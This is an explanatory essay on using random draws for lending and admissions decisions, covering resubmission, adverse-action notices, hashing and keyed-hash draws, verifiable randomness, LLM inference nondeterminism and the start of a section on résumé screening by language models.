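The same test raises doubts about using lotteries for some commercial decisions. If the training programme in the running example has 300 places for 1,000 near-identical applicants, most of them must lose, and a lottery treats their claims equally. If the programme has room for everyone and the 30% target only copies what reviewers used to do, the argument from claims gives no reason to refuse anyone at random. Many lending decisions are closer to the second case. A bank with money to lend can approve every applicant it expects to repay, so it needs another reason for a lottery, such as uncertainty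 about its predictions or fairness between groups.

### Running the model until it approves

In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) study a standard of fairness between groups called equalised odds. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and likewise for people who would default. A fixed rule often can't meet this standard, but a partly random one can. In their example, a bank approves everyone whose credit score is above an upper threshold, refuses everyone below a lower one, and flips a coin for the rest.

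A client in the middle range can then ask the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. If the bank agrees each time, everyone above the lower threshold eventually gets a loan. The bank is then back to a single fixed cut-off, the lower threshold, which in general does not satisfy equalised odds.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 loan applicants score above the upper threshold and another 200 fall between the two thresholds. The bank approves about 300 on the first run. If applicants in the middle can ask for up to five runs, it approves about 394. With no limit, it approves all 400, and those in the middle need two runs on average to be approved. Logging p and u does not prevent resubmission, because every entry would be correct. The bank would have to notice that several entries belong to one person.

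A closed pool avoids the problem. The deployer collects applications until a deadline, allows one per person, and makes a single draw. A refused applicant cannot get another draw until the next round. In the ten-applicant example, D has a 33% chance in the partial lottery, however often D contacts the office. The deployer has to enforce the limit of one entry per person, as the US lottery for H-1B work visas shows. Something must also stop the deployer from repeating the draw until it likes the winners. For example, it could announce in advance which public random number it will use.

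Rolling applications have no such deadline. The deployer decides each case as it arrives, so a second submission looks like a new case and gets a fresh draw. Grouping applications into weekly or monthly pools only slows retries. Someone with p = 0.3 who enters 12 monthly draws has a 98.6% chance of winning at least one. The software therefore needs a way to find or recompute the applicant's earlier u.

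### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

A US lender also has to give specific reasons for its refusals under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The 30-day deadline also limits a lender's closed pool to less than a month.

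The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. When the refusal rests on a credit score, the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the reasons must be specific. Under the regulation's text, as quoted in the forum thread *reg b adverse action*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could not rely on the reasons in its sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate.

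None of these rules mentions a random draw. The nearest case in the CFPB's comment is an application that the scoring system neither approves nor refuses because it falls into a "gray band". If a member of staff then reviews the file and refuses it, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the review. A lottery for the middle range replaces the staff review with a random draw. By analogy, the notice should name the factors that kept the applicant below the upper threshold and also state that a random draw decided the case. Without the second statement, the notice would hide why another applicant with the same score got a loan. Citing the draw alone would leave out the credit factors and might count as citing an internal policy. This reading is an inference from the text, and a lender would need legal advice before relying on it.

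The lender can give such reasons only if it knows where p came from. A scoring formula has identifiable factors. If a language model outputs only an estimate that 30% of loan officers would approve, the lender has no record of what produced that number, and an explanation the model writes afterwards may not describe the real factors.

An applicant who receives an accurate notice also learns that the same application could have succeeded. If the lender makes a fresh draw for every submission, she has a good reason to send it again unchanged.

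## Hashing the application: turning a random classifier into a fixed one

The lender can remove that reason by computing u from the application, so that identical applications always get the same draw. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a fixed rule of this kind can copy a random classifier. Random classifiers are common because many methods for training a model to meet fairness targets produce several models and a probability of using each. Some organisations object to using these classifiers, which are hard to test and debug and can give one person two different answers.

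### A draw computed from the file

A hash is a function that turns an input into a number within a set range, always the same number for the same input. Any computer file can be read as one long number x. In a simple hash, the deployer picks two random numbers a and b once, then for each application computes a × x + b, divides the result by a prime number and keeps the remainder. Dividing the remainder by the prime gives u. The table uses a = 37, b = 5 and the prime 101 for three applications that all have p = 0.51.

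| x | 37x + 5 | Remainder | u | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 375 | 72 | 0.71 | Refuse |
| 11 | 412 | 8 | 0.08 | Accept |
| 12 | 449 | 45 | 0.45 | Accept |

The rule is still to accept if u is below p. The usual way to make a random classifier fixed is to accept whenever p is above one half, and this cut-off would accept all three applications. Over 1,000 such applications, the random classifier refuses about 490, the hash refuses a similar number, and the cut-off refuses none.

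This hash is pairwise independent. For any two different applications, every pair of remainders is equally likely when the deployer picks a and b, so knowing one applicant's draw doesn't help predict another's. Pairwise independence is enough to keep the total close to its target, but it doesn't extend to three applications. The remainders in the table go up by 37 each time, with 101 subtracted whenever the result exceeds 100, so someone who knew two of them could work out the third. A deployer who wants to keep the draws secret needs a stronger hash. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues first shortened each input with a 128-bit cryptographic hash, then applied a pairwise-independent hash with about 4.3 billion possible results.

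### When a fixed rule can match a random one

Cotter and colleagues compare the fixed rule with the random classifier on rates across many people, such as the acceptance rate or the error rate within a group, because a single yes or no can't match a person's probability p. How closely these rates match depends on how random the original decisions were and on what they call point masses, meaning many identical applications.

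They prove that there is always some measure on which every fixed rule misses by at least the identical applications' share of the pool multiplied by the smaller of p and 1 − p. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications are identical and have p = 0.3. A fixed rule must give all 100 the same answer, so it misses by at least 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, on that measure. If p were 0.01, the minimum miss would be only 0.001.

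Hashing also has an upper limit on its error, which Wu and colleagues restate in a simpler form. The variance of the accepted share is at most the share of the largest group with the same hash input, multiplied by the average of p(1 − p), plus a small rounding term. For 1,000 different files with p = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 14 acceptances, the same as with fresh draws. If there were only 100 different files, each sent in by ten people, it would be about 46. If all 1,000 files were identical, the hash would accept everyone or no one.

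The running example therefore works only if the near-identical applications differ somewhere. A form of only tick-boxes could produce many exact duplicates, and the deployer would have to add something like the applicant's name to the hashed text to tell them apart.

A plain cut-off has no such guarantee. It comes close to the random classifier when most values of p are already near 0 or 1, but a more varied pool doesn't bring it any closer. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) still makes a random classifier fixed by picking the most likely option, and the loss should be small because that classifier is already nearly fixed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses a majority vote over random numbers drawn in advance. A vote suits cases that have a right answer, but it doesn't preserve a split. With p = 0.3, a vote of 11 draws would accept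 about 8% of the time rather than 30%.

### Results on six datasets

Cotter and colleagues trained random classifiers on six datasets and compared fixed versions of each. In the main test, a classifier had to detect as many true cases as possible at four false-positive rates, while keeping its detection rates for a protected group close to those for everyone. Each resulting classifier was a random choice among three to five models. The table shows how much the fixed versions differed from the random one on new data, first in the sum of the four detection rates and then in the gap between the protected group's detection rates and everyone's.

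| Task | Detection: cut-off | Detection: hashing | Gap: cut-off | Gap: hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Matching business listings | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| High-crime communities | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

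Hashing did clearly better than the cut-off on the bar exam data, where the cut-off undid much of what the fairness training had achieved. The cut-off did slightly better on the reoffending data. In another test, the models predicted a number instead of yes or no, and hashing was compared with averaging their predictions. Averaging failed on four of the six datasets.

Recommendation systems often give many items tied scores. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), breaking ties with a hash gave a ranking score of 0.170 on Amazon data, compared with an average of 0.169 over all random orders. The standard deviation across 100 hashes was 0.001. Leaving tied items in the order of the input file gave 0.847, so an arbitrary but fixed order can be very misleading.

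*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) extends the method to classifiers that must be accurate for several populations at once. Suppose there are ten populations and ten models, and each model is wrong about everyone in a different population and right about everyone else. Choosing a model at random for each person gives every population a 10% error rate, but using one model for everyone gives one population a 100% error rate. The paper's algorithm uses the majority label for common inputs whose training labels clearly lean one way, and hashes the rest. It requires each input to have the same chance of each label in every population. The paper proves, under a standard assumption about computation, that no efficient method works in general without this condition.

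### Orderliness and the spam filter

Cotter and colleagues use "orderliness" as a loose term for how consistently a classifier treats similar inputs. Making a new random draw for each decision is the least orderly method, since even the same file can get two different answers, and a plain cut-off is the most orderly. Hashing gives identical files the same answer, but changing one character in a file leads to an unrelated draw.

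In their example, a spammer can get past a filter that decides at random by resending the same message. A filter that hashes the whole message gives identical copies the same answer, so the spammer changes the whitespace in each copy to get a new draw. An applicant who submits five versions of an application with different spacing likewise gets five draws.

The remedy is to sort applications into clusters and hash the cluster instead of the file, so that everyone in a cluster gets the same random draw. Deleting all whitespace before hashing is a very weak form of this. A stronger form might group applicants with similar exam marks and years of experience.

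Clustering has two drawbacks. The designer has to decide which differences matter and be able to justify separate draws for people on either side of a cluster's edge. The number of people accepted also varies more. If 1,000 applicants with p = 0.3 fall into 25 equal clusters, the standard deviation is 92 acceptances, compared with 14 when each applicant gets a separate draw.

For a random choice among several models, Cotter and colleagues reduce the second drawback with a method they call variable binning. Within each cluster, software lines up the applications by a score and gives each model a stretch of the line in proportion to its probability. A model with a 30% probability decides about 30% of the applications in every cluster. In the detection test, variable binning needed fewer bins than hashing for the same accuracy. But in the test with predicted numbers, it moved the fairness measure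 by up to 0.18, compared with at most 0.07 for hashing.

### Opposite answers for near-identical people

Clustering leaves open how much unfairness hashing causes between similar people, and Wu and colleagues set out to measure it. Their version of metric fairness says that two people's chances of acceptance may differ by at most

α × d + β

where d is the distance between the two people on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer wants α and β to be small. For a fixed rule, they replace the difference in chances with the probability that the two people get opposite answers, calculated before anyone has picked the hash.

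Suppose the people in a group are as similar as you like, and half have a p slightly above 0.5 and half slightly below. The random classifier easily meets the standard. Hashing gives any two of them unrelated draws, so they get opposite answers about half the time. Making the people more similar shrinks α × d towards zero but doesn't change how often their answers differ. Hashing therefore fails the standard for every pair in the group unless β is nearly 0.5.

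A single random threshold avoids this. The deployer draws one number, keeps it, and accepts everyone whose p is above it. Two people get opposite answers only if the threshold falls between their values of p, so people with values of 0.50 and 0.51 have a 1% chance of getting opposite answers. Wu and colleagues prove that this method preserves the original classifier's fairness exactly, apart from rounding.

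Using one threshold for everyone makes the number of acceptances unreliable, since 1,000 applicants with the same p all get the same answer. The number is also unreliable when p varies. If the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.2 accepts 80% of applicants and a threshold of 0.9 accepts 10%. The deployer uses only one threshold, so the acceptance rate can be far from the average over all possible thresholds, which is the correct rate.

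Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, draw a new threshold for each decision from a range chosen to keep accuracy high. They assume that people improve their features whenever the gain makes it worthwhile. With a fixed threshold, reaching it may be just worthwhile for one applicant but not for an almost identical one. Randomizing the threshold reduces the resulting difference in their expected outcomes. They measured unfairness as the largest difference in expected outcomes between two people, relative to the distance between them. On credit scores, unfairness fell from 4.4 to 0.1, while F1, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school records, unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.2, but F1 fell much further, from 0.68 to 0.55. Drawing new thresholds also makes the total reliable again, but it lets people gain by resubmitting.

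### Giving similar applications the same draw

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise based on locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar inputs in the same bucket. In their definition, the chance that two applications land in different buckets equals the distance d between them. An ordinary pairwise-independent hash then gives each bucket its own draw. This is a form of clustering with random cluster boundaries, so no pair of similar people is certain to be separated.

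*On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) describes a simple version for inputs of zeros and ones, such as a form with yes-or-no fields. The hash reads only a few randomly chosen fields, and two applications share a bucket if they match on all of them.

Let p be the lower of two people's acceptance probabilities and p′ the higher. Apart from rounding, the chance that they get opposite answers is

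(p′ − p) + 2p(1 − p′)d

The first part is the chance of different decisions under a single threshold, and the second is the increase from sometimes giving the two people separate draws, which is at most d/2. For two people with p = 0.3 and a distance of 0.05, the chance of different decisions is about 2%, compared with 42% when the deployer hashes the whole file.

That figure is an average over possible hashes, but the deployer must choose one. In an example from Wu and colleagues with α = 1 and β = 0, the chosen hash has at least a 75% chance of giving both members the same answer in at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05. Their proof of this step assumes less variation between hashes than they establish, and the average alone is enough to guarantee only about 68%. Either way, the guarantee for a particular hash is much weaker than the average suggests.

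The method also can't fix a p that differs greatly between similar applicants. In the funding lotteries that Goldberg and colleagues examined, a small change in one review could change an applicant's p a lot, so two similar applicants could get different decisions even if they shared a draw.

### Five applicants under three rules

Suppose A, B and C are recent graduates with nearly identical files, and D and E are career changers with similar files. The five applicants' values of p add up to 2, so a good split accepts two of them.

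| Applicant | p | Hash of the whole file | Single threshold | Locality-sensitive hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Refuse (u = 0.72) | Refuse (0.57) | Refuse (u = 0.64) |
| B | 0.41 | Accept (u = 0.08) | Refuse (0.57) | Refuse (u = 0.64) |
| C | 0.42 | Refuse (u = 0.45) | Refuse (0.57) | Refuse (u = 0.64) |
| D | 0.38 | Refuse (u = 0.91) | Refuse (0.57) | Accept (u = 0.23) |
| E | 0.39 | Accept (u = 0.26) | Refuse (0.57) | Accept (u = 0.23) |

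Hashing the whole file accepts two people, but B gets in while A and C do not. The single threshold treats everyone alike and accepts nobody, though in 38% of draws it would accept all five. The locality-sensitive hash accepts two and gives everyone in a group the same decision, though with other draws it could have accepted none, three or five. The standard deviation of the number accepted is 1.1 for the whole-file hash, 1.8 for the locality-sensitive hash with these buckets, and 2.4 for the single threshold.

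If A adds a blank line and applies again, hashing the whole file gives A a new 40% chance. The single threshold gives A no new chance, and neither does the locality-sensitive hash unless the change moves A into another bucket.

### Choosing between the split, similar treatment and resistance to edits

With 1,000 near-identical applicants, the designer can't both split them reliably and treat them similarly. Accepting 300 and refusing 700 gives different decisions to the two applicants in 42% of all pairs, whatever method produces the draws. The next table shows the compromise when each application has 100 yes-or-no fields, two applicants typically differ in five of them, and everyone has p = 0.3. The last column assumes that a refused applicant changes one field without affecting p.

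| Fields the hash reads | Pairs with opposite answers | Standard deviation of acceptances | Chance that the edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single threshold) | 0% | 458 | 0% |
| 10 | 17% | 355 | 3% |
| 50 | 39% | 128 | 12% |
| Whole file | 42% | 14 | 30% |

Hashing more fields makes the total more reliable, but it also gives different draws to more pairs of similar people and lets applicants improve their result through more kinds of edits. No row in the table is good on every measure. Locality-sensitive hashing is more useful when the pool contains many different kinds of applicant, because the draws then average out across the kinds while similar people still share a draw.

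The hash also resists edits less well when someone plans them. Kapralov and colleagues prove that a person who chooses each query after seeing the last answer can find a close input that the hash fails to match. If the hash fails on a fraction δ of queries, finding a failure takes about 1/δ random attempts, but the number of planned attempts grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. An applicant would probably need more attempts than their attacker, who sees directly whether a match failed, because the applicant sees only an acceptance or a refusal.

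Applicants can also share what they learn about a fixed rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) simulated people who adjust their features to get past a secret decision tree and report the outcomes to one another. On credit card data, the secret tree lost its advantage within 100 shared reports and ended up less accurate than a published random choice between two trees. A single threshold has the same weakness if applicants can estimate their own p. The random choice withstood the sharing because it used a fresh draw each time, but nobody in the simulation could resubmit.

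The hash doesn't have to use the same information as the model. Wu and colleagues suggest hashing only the attributes on which people deserve similar treatment, while the model uses whatever predicts best. A deployer could hash exam results and past employers but leave out the covering letter. Rewriting the letter might still raise p, but it would not produce a new draw. Hashing the applicant's identity instead of the content would prevent any edit from changing the draw, but two people with identical files would again get unrelated draws.

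## One fixed draw per person: keyed hashes of identity

A system that aims to accept 30% of near-identical applicants needs unrelated draws for them, and hashing each applicant's identity provides these. By Wu and colleagues' standard, this treats similar people no better than hashing the whole file does. It does improve how the system treats one person over several submissions.

The design below is a proposal that combines standard cryptographic parts. The example is again the training programme, with 1,000 applicants who all have p = 0.3.

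### From an identity to a decision

The deployer first establishes who each applicant is, using an identifier that another body issues and checks, such as a national identity number. An email address is unsuitable because anyone can open another. Software then puts the identifier in a standard form, for example without spaces or hyphens, so that each person's identifier is always the same text.

The software then joins the identifier to labels for the deployer, the decision and the round. A round is the period during which people keep the same draw, such as one intake. With these labels, a person gets separate draws at different organisations, for different decisions at one organisation, and at the next intake. The software leaves out the contents of the application and the time of submission. The labels need separators, because without them programme 1 in round 12 and programme 11 in round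 2 would both become 112, and an applicant would have the same draw in both.

A keyed hash turns this text and a secret key into a number. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specify the usual method, which they designed for checking that nobody has altered a message. It applies an ordinary hash function H twice:

HMAC = H(K₂ followed by H(K₁ followed by the text))

K₁ and K₂ are the secret key combined with two different fixed patterns. The inner hash mixes the key with the text, and the outer hash mixes the key with the result. A single pass would be weaker because, with several common hash functions, someone who has seen the hash of a key followed by a text can compute the keyed hash of some longer texts without knowing the key.

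HMAC is also a US government standard, set out in *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) from the standards agency NIST. In June 2025, NIST asked for comments on a plan to withdraw that document and move its content to a new publication.

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, outputs 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then a to f for 10 to 15). The table follows one applicant, Ana, using the first four digits of an invented output.

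| Step | Ana's application |
|---|---|
| Verified identifier | Identity number 48-213-907 |
| Standard form | 48213907 |
| Text to hash | college; training-programme; 2027-spring; 48213907 |
| Start of the keyed hash | 9eb8 |
| As an ordinary number | 9 × 4,096 + 14 × 256 + 11 × 16 + 8 = 40,632 |
| Draw | u = 40,632 / 65,536 = 0.62 |
| Decision at p = 0.3 | Refuse, because 0.62 is not below 0.3 |

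Four digits allow 65,536 values of u, which already puts each person's chance within 0.002 percentage points of p. Real software would use more digits, with no extra computation.

The same draw can settle a decision with several options if the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 among them. With 30% acceptances, 20% waiting-list places and 50% refusals, a u below 0.3 means acceptance, a u from 0.3 up to 0.5 means the waiting list, and a u of 0.5 or more means refusal. The options should run from best to worst, because otherwise a stronger application can lead to a worse outcome. If the waiting list came first, it would cover 0 to 0.2 and acceptance would cover 0.2 to 0.5. If a stronger application then raised the waiting-list share to 30% and the acceptance share to 40%, someone with u = 0.25 would move from acceptance to the waiting list.

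### What an edit is worth

If Ana sends the same file again, nothing in the calculation changes and she is refused again. If she completes a relevant course and p rises to 0.4, she is still refused, because she needs a p above 0.62. An applicant with u = 0.35 who made the same improvement would get in.

The next table shows the chance of at least one acceptance for someone who applies once and then edits the file up to five times. Cosmetic edits leave p at 0.3. Each real improvement raises p by 0.02, so it reaches 0.4 after the fifth.

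| Edits so far | Cosmetic, fixed u | Cosmetic, new u each time | Real, fixed u | Real, new u each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 51% | 32% | 52% |
| 2 | 30% | 66% | 34% | 69% |
| 3 | 30% | 76% | 36% | 80% |
| 4 | 30% | 83% | 38% | 88% |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 40% | 93% |

With a fixed u, an applicant's chance of success equals the highest p they ever reach. If each edit draws a new u instead, changing the font five times raises that chance far more than five real improvements would under a fixed u.

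Across people, the hash outputs behave like separate random draws, so the total still varies by chance by about 14 acceptances either way, as it would with fresh draws. But fixing the draw stops resubmissions from raising the total. If every refused applicant sent the same file up to four more times, the total would stay near 300, compared with about 830 under fresh draws. A deployer with a deadline and exactly 300 places could sort these equally strong applicants by u and accept the lowest 300.

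### Lucky identifiers and exposed keys

Without a secret key, anyone who knows how u is computed can work it out before applying. Suppose the deployer hashes email addresses with no key. An applicant who hashes ten addresses at home has a 97% chance of finding at least one with u below 0.3, and can then apply once with that address. The deployer sees only the successful application.

An identifier that nobody can change would prevent this search, but people could still find out in advance that they would lose. Those with a high u would have little reason to apply, so the deployer would accept more than 30% of the people who did.

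A guessable key is nearly as bad. Suppose 30 applicants, nine accepted and 21 refused, compare results and test a list of a million common passwords as keys. A wrong key would reproduce all 30 results only about once in 90 million tries, so if the real key is on the list, they will almost certainly identify it.

Krawczyk and colleagues therefore require a random key and strongly discourage any key shorter than the hash output, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. A random key of that length is infeasible to guess. They also advise replacing keys periodically to limit the damage if one leaks. In this design a new key gives everyone a new u, so replacing the key in the middle of a round would give every refused applicant who reapplied another chance. The deployer should normally change the key between rounds.

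If a key leaks during a round, the deployer can keep the recorded draws for people it has already decided on and use a new key for everyone else. Keeping the key in a separate service makes a leak less likely. The admissions software sends the service a verified identifier and gets back only u. The service logs each request, so there is a record if a staff member looks up hundreds of draws.

### One person with several identities

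A person gets one draw for each identity the system recognizes. If it treats each passport number as a person, someone with two passports has a 51% chance of at least one success at p = 0.3. If the deployer hashes names, each spelling gets its own draw. "José García", "Jose Garcia" and "GARCIA, José" would give one man three draws and a 66% chance.

A stricter standard form can remove accents, capitals and differences in word order. But the more differences it removes, the more often it treats two people as one. Two women named Maria Garcia with the same date of birth would share a draw, and the software might treat the second woman's application as a resubmission of the first's. An official number avoids both problems if each person has exactly one. The hash can't check this, so the deployer has to enforce it before hashing.

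### How long a draw should last

If the deployer leaves the round out of the hashed text, a bad draw is permanent. An applicant with u = 0.95 would be turned down every year for a programme that gives most people a 30% chance. Over ten annual intakes, 70% of applicants with p = 0.3 would never get in, compared with about 3% if each intake used a new draw.

Very short rounds cause the opposite problem, because everyone who reapplies gets a new chance each round. The deployer should base the length of a round on how often the decision arises. For a training programme, a round is one intake. The right length is less obvious for a loan, since people can apply on any day, but a lender might keep each draw for six months or a year. New rounds should start on fixed dates, and nothing an applicant does should start one early. An applicant whose circumstances improve during a round doesn't need a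 new draw, because the improvement raises p.

### An operator who chooses the key

A secret key stops applicants from choosing their draws, but whoever generates the key can still choose them by trying keys until one gives the desired results. Getting one friend with p = 0.3 accepted takes about three tries on average. Getting ten such friends accepted with the same key takes about 170,000, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and the chosen key would look as random as any other.

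Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, distinguishes knowing what a public algorithm does from being able to check that officials ran it correctly in a particular case. Publishing the code of a lottery isn't enough for the check, because the code is consistent with any winner. In a follow-up post, Princeton CITP works through a solution for an airport that wants to search 5% of travellers at random:

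1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read R from it, and the agency can't swap R for another number later.
2. Officials roll dice in public to get a second number, Q.
3. The agency uses R + Q as the day's key. A public function of the key and a traveller's name decides whether to search that traveller.
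4. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R. Travellers can check it against the commitment and repeat the calculation for their own names.

The agency has to fix R before it knows Q, so it can't control the key. Travellers don't know R, so they can't predict the result. A training college could do the same for each intake, with HMAC as the public function. It could commit to a long random R by publishing an ordinary hash of it.

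The public number Q is essential because a commitment alone proves only that the operator didn't change the key after sealing it. An operator who already knows the friends' identity numbers can pick a favourable key beforehand. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, a public random value of this kind must be verifiable, unpredictable when the organiser announces the procedure, and beyond the control of any plausible group of cheats. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, uses lottery results or the last digits of stock prices to select volunteers for its nominating committee.

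A reader pointed out a weakness in the airport scheme: smugglers could send someone through, see whether officers search them, and use the same name again if they don't. Princeton CITP agreed that the name has to be something unique that the traveller can't control, and suggested adding the current time or always searching people who return. Repeatable answers are a problem at an airport, but they suit applications, because applicants come back after a bad result and the deployer wants them to get the same answer. Adding the time would give them a new draw with each resubmission.

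The college must wait until the round closes to reveal the key, or later applicants could work out their draws. Once the key is public, anyone who knows a person's identity number can compute that person's u and, with a rough idea of p, guess whether the college accepted them.

### Checking a draw while the key stays secret

A verifiable random function (VRF) lets people check a draw without learning the secret key. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, describe it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. The deployer generates a secret key and publishes the matching public key. For each applicant, the deployer uses the secret key to compute a hash output and a short proof (80 bytes in one version). Ana can use the public key, her own text and the proof to confirm that the output is correct. She can't compute the output for anyone else, so the round can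 stay open.

The most important property here is uniqueness, meaning nobody can find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same text and public key. An operator therefore can't show Ana one draw and an auditor another. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues guarantee uniqueness for the RSA version only if the keys were generated honestly, which is a poor assumption when the deployer is the party people want to check. The elliptic-curve version guarantees uniqueness even if the keys were generated dishonestly, as long as the person checking gets the curve's settings from a trusted source.

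Uniqueness doesn't stop an operator from generating thousands of key pairs and publishing the one that suits it best. The remedy is again to fix the key first. The operator publishes its public key, waits for a public random value such as a lottery result, and adds that value to everyone's text. In the elliptic-curve version, an unpredictable input then gives an unpredictable output no matter how the operator made the keys, provided the checker also validates the public key.

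The proofs don't hide the text that went into them, so anyone with the public key can test guesses against a proof. An eight-digit identity number has only 100 million possible values, and someone could quickly try them all against a published list of proofs to identify the applicants. The deployer should send each proof only to the person it concerns.

A proof also tells the applicant her u. Someone with a u of 0.31 then knows that a tiny improvement would be enough, and someone at 0.95 knows there is no point in trying. The deployer can avoid this by sending the proofs after the round closes. Applicants then wait as long as they would for a revealed key, but other people's draws stay private.

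Neither method verifies p. An operator who sees that an unwelcome applicant has u = 0.28 could lower p from 0.3 to 0.25, and the proof of u would still be valid.

### Why a seed is not enough

A deployer could try to do without p by turning Ana's keyed hash into a seed and letting a language model decide with that seed. On an ordinary server, the same file and seed may not produce the same answer each time, even though they should.

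Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where a seed would have had no effect. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

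The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against a popular explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short note on the lab's work, says that he had believed this explanation too.

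The number of requests the server handles together, called the batch size, depends on how many other people are using it. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the results. Ana's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can swap their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

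The lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

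That slowdown can affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing a repeatable answer slowed a whole batch by 56%, because every request in it had to use the slower kernels. It proposes generating text quickly, checking it, and redoing the parts that fail, so the extra work depends on how many requests need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and pads the batches so that the calculations always have the same shape. It processed 15–324% more text than batch-invariant methods in the same time.

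*Vosti* (2026) points out that the whole system has to be repeatable, not just the kernels, because the scheduler, which decides what to process together, and the cache of earlier results also affect what the kernels receive. Someone running an open-weight model can arrange this, but someone using a model through an API depends on the provider. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise treats batch-invariant serving as separate from setting a seed.

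Even a perfectly repeatable model would guarantee the same decision only for an unchanged file. As with any fixed seed, Ana could add a blank line and in effect get a new draw.

### Where to put the draw and when to store p

The draw should therefore come after the model, as in the outside lotteries, with the keyed hash supplying u. Rounding differences can then change the decision only for people whose u is close to p. If p varies by up to 0.001 in either direction, about two applicants in 1,000 are close enough to be affected.

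Estimates of p may vary much more when the model reasons before giving them. Suppose repeated runs on one file give values spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.35. An applicant who submits the file five times benefits from the highest of the five estimates, which raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to about 33%. A fresh draw each time would have raised it to 83%, so the fixed u prevents most of the harm. To remove the rest, the deployer can store p after the first run and return the same decision whenever the identical file comes back. The applicant could still make small edits to seek a higher estimate, though never one above 0.35 in this example. Averaging several runs for each new version would narrow the range further.

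Storing p, along with a hash of the file and the model version, before the software computes u prevents an operator from adjusting p to suit the draw. The service that holds the key can enforce this order by returning u only after it has received p.

Stored values also protect against model updates. Without them, if an update raises p from 0.30 to 0.34 for all 1,000 applicants, about 40 previously refused people would get in by resubmitting the same file. The deployer can keep using the old version until the round ends, including for edited files. If the update corrects a real mistake, the deployer should automatically reconsider every refused applicant, using the same u, so that the correction doesn't benefit only those who reapply.

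A deployer who keeps these records could instead draw u once from an ordinary random number generator and store it. This is simpler, and there is no key to leak. But an auditor could not tell whether the stored u was the deployer's first draw or its tenth. With a committed key and a public random value, the auditor can recompute u. Neither method limits how far an applicant can raise p by rewriting the file.

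## Rewriting and resubmitting: résumé screening by language models

Even with a fixed draw, an applicant can raise p by rewriting the résumé, and a chatbot can produce a new version in seconds. How much rewriting helps depends on how much a screening model's score changes when only the wording is different and the qualifications are the same. Several audits from 2026 are relevant here.

### The same qualifications in different words

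In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. Each résumé came in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, polished AI prose, and the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed the few versions that changed the facts.

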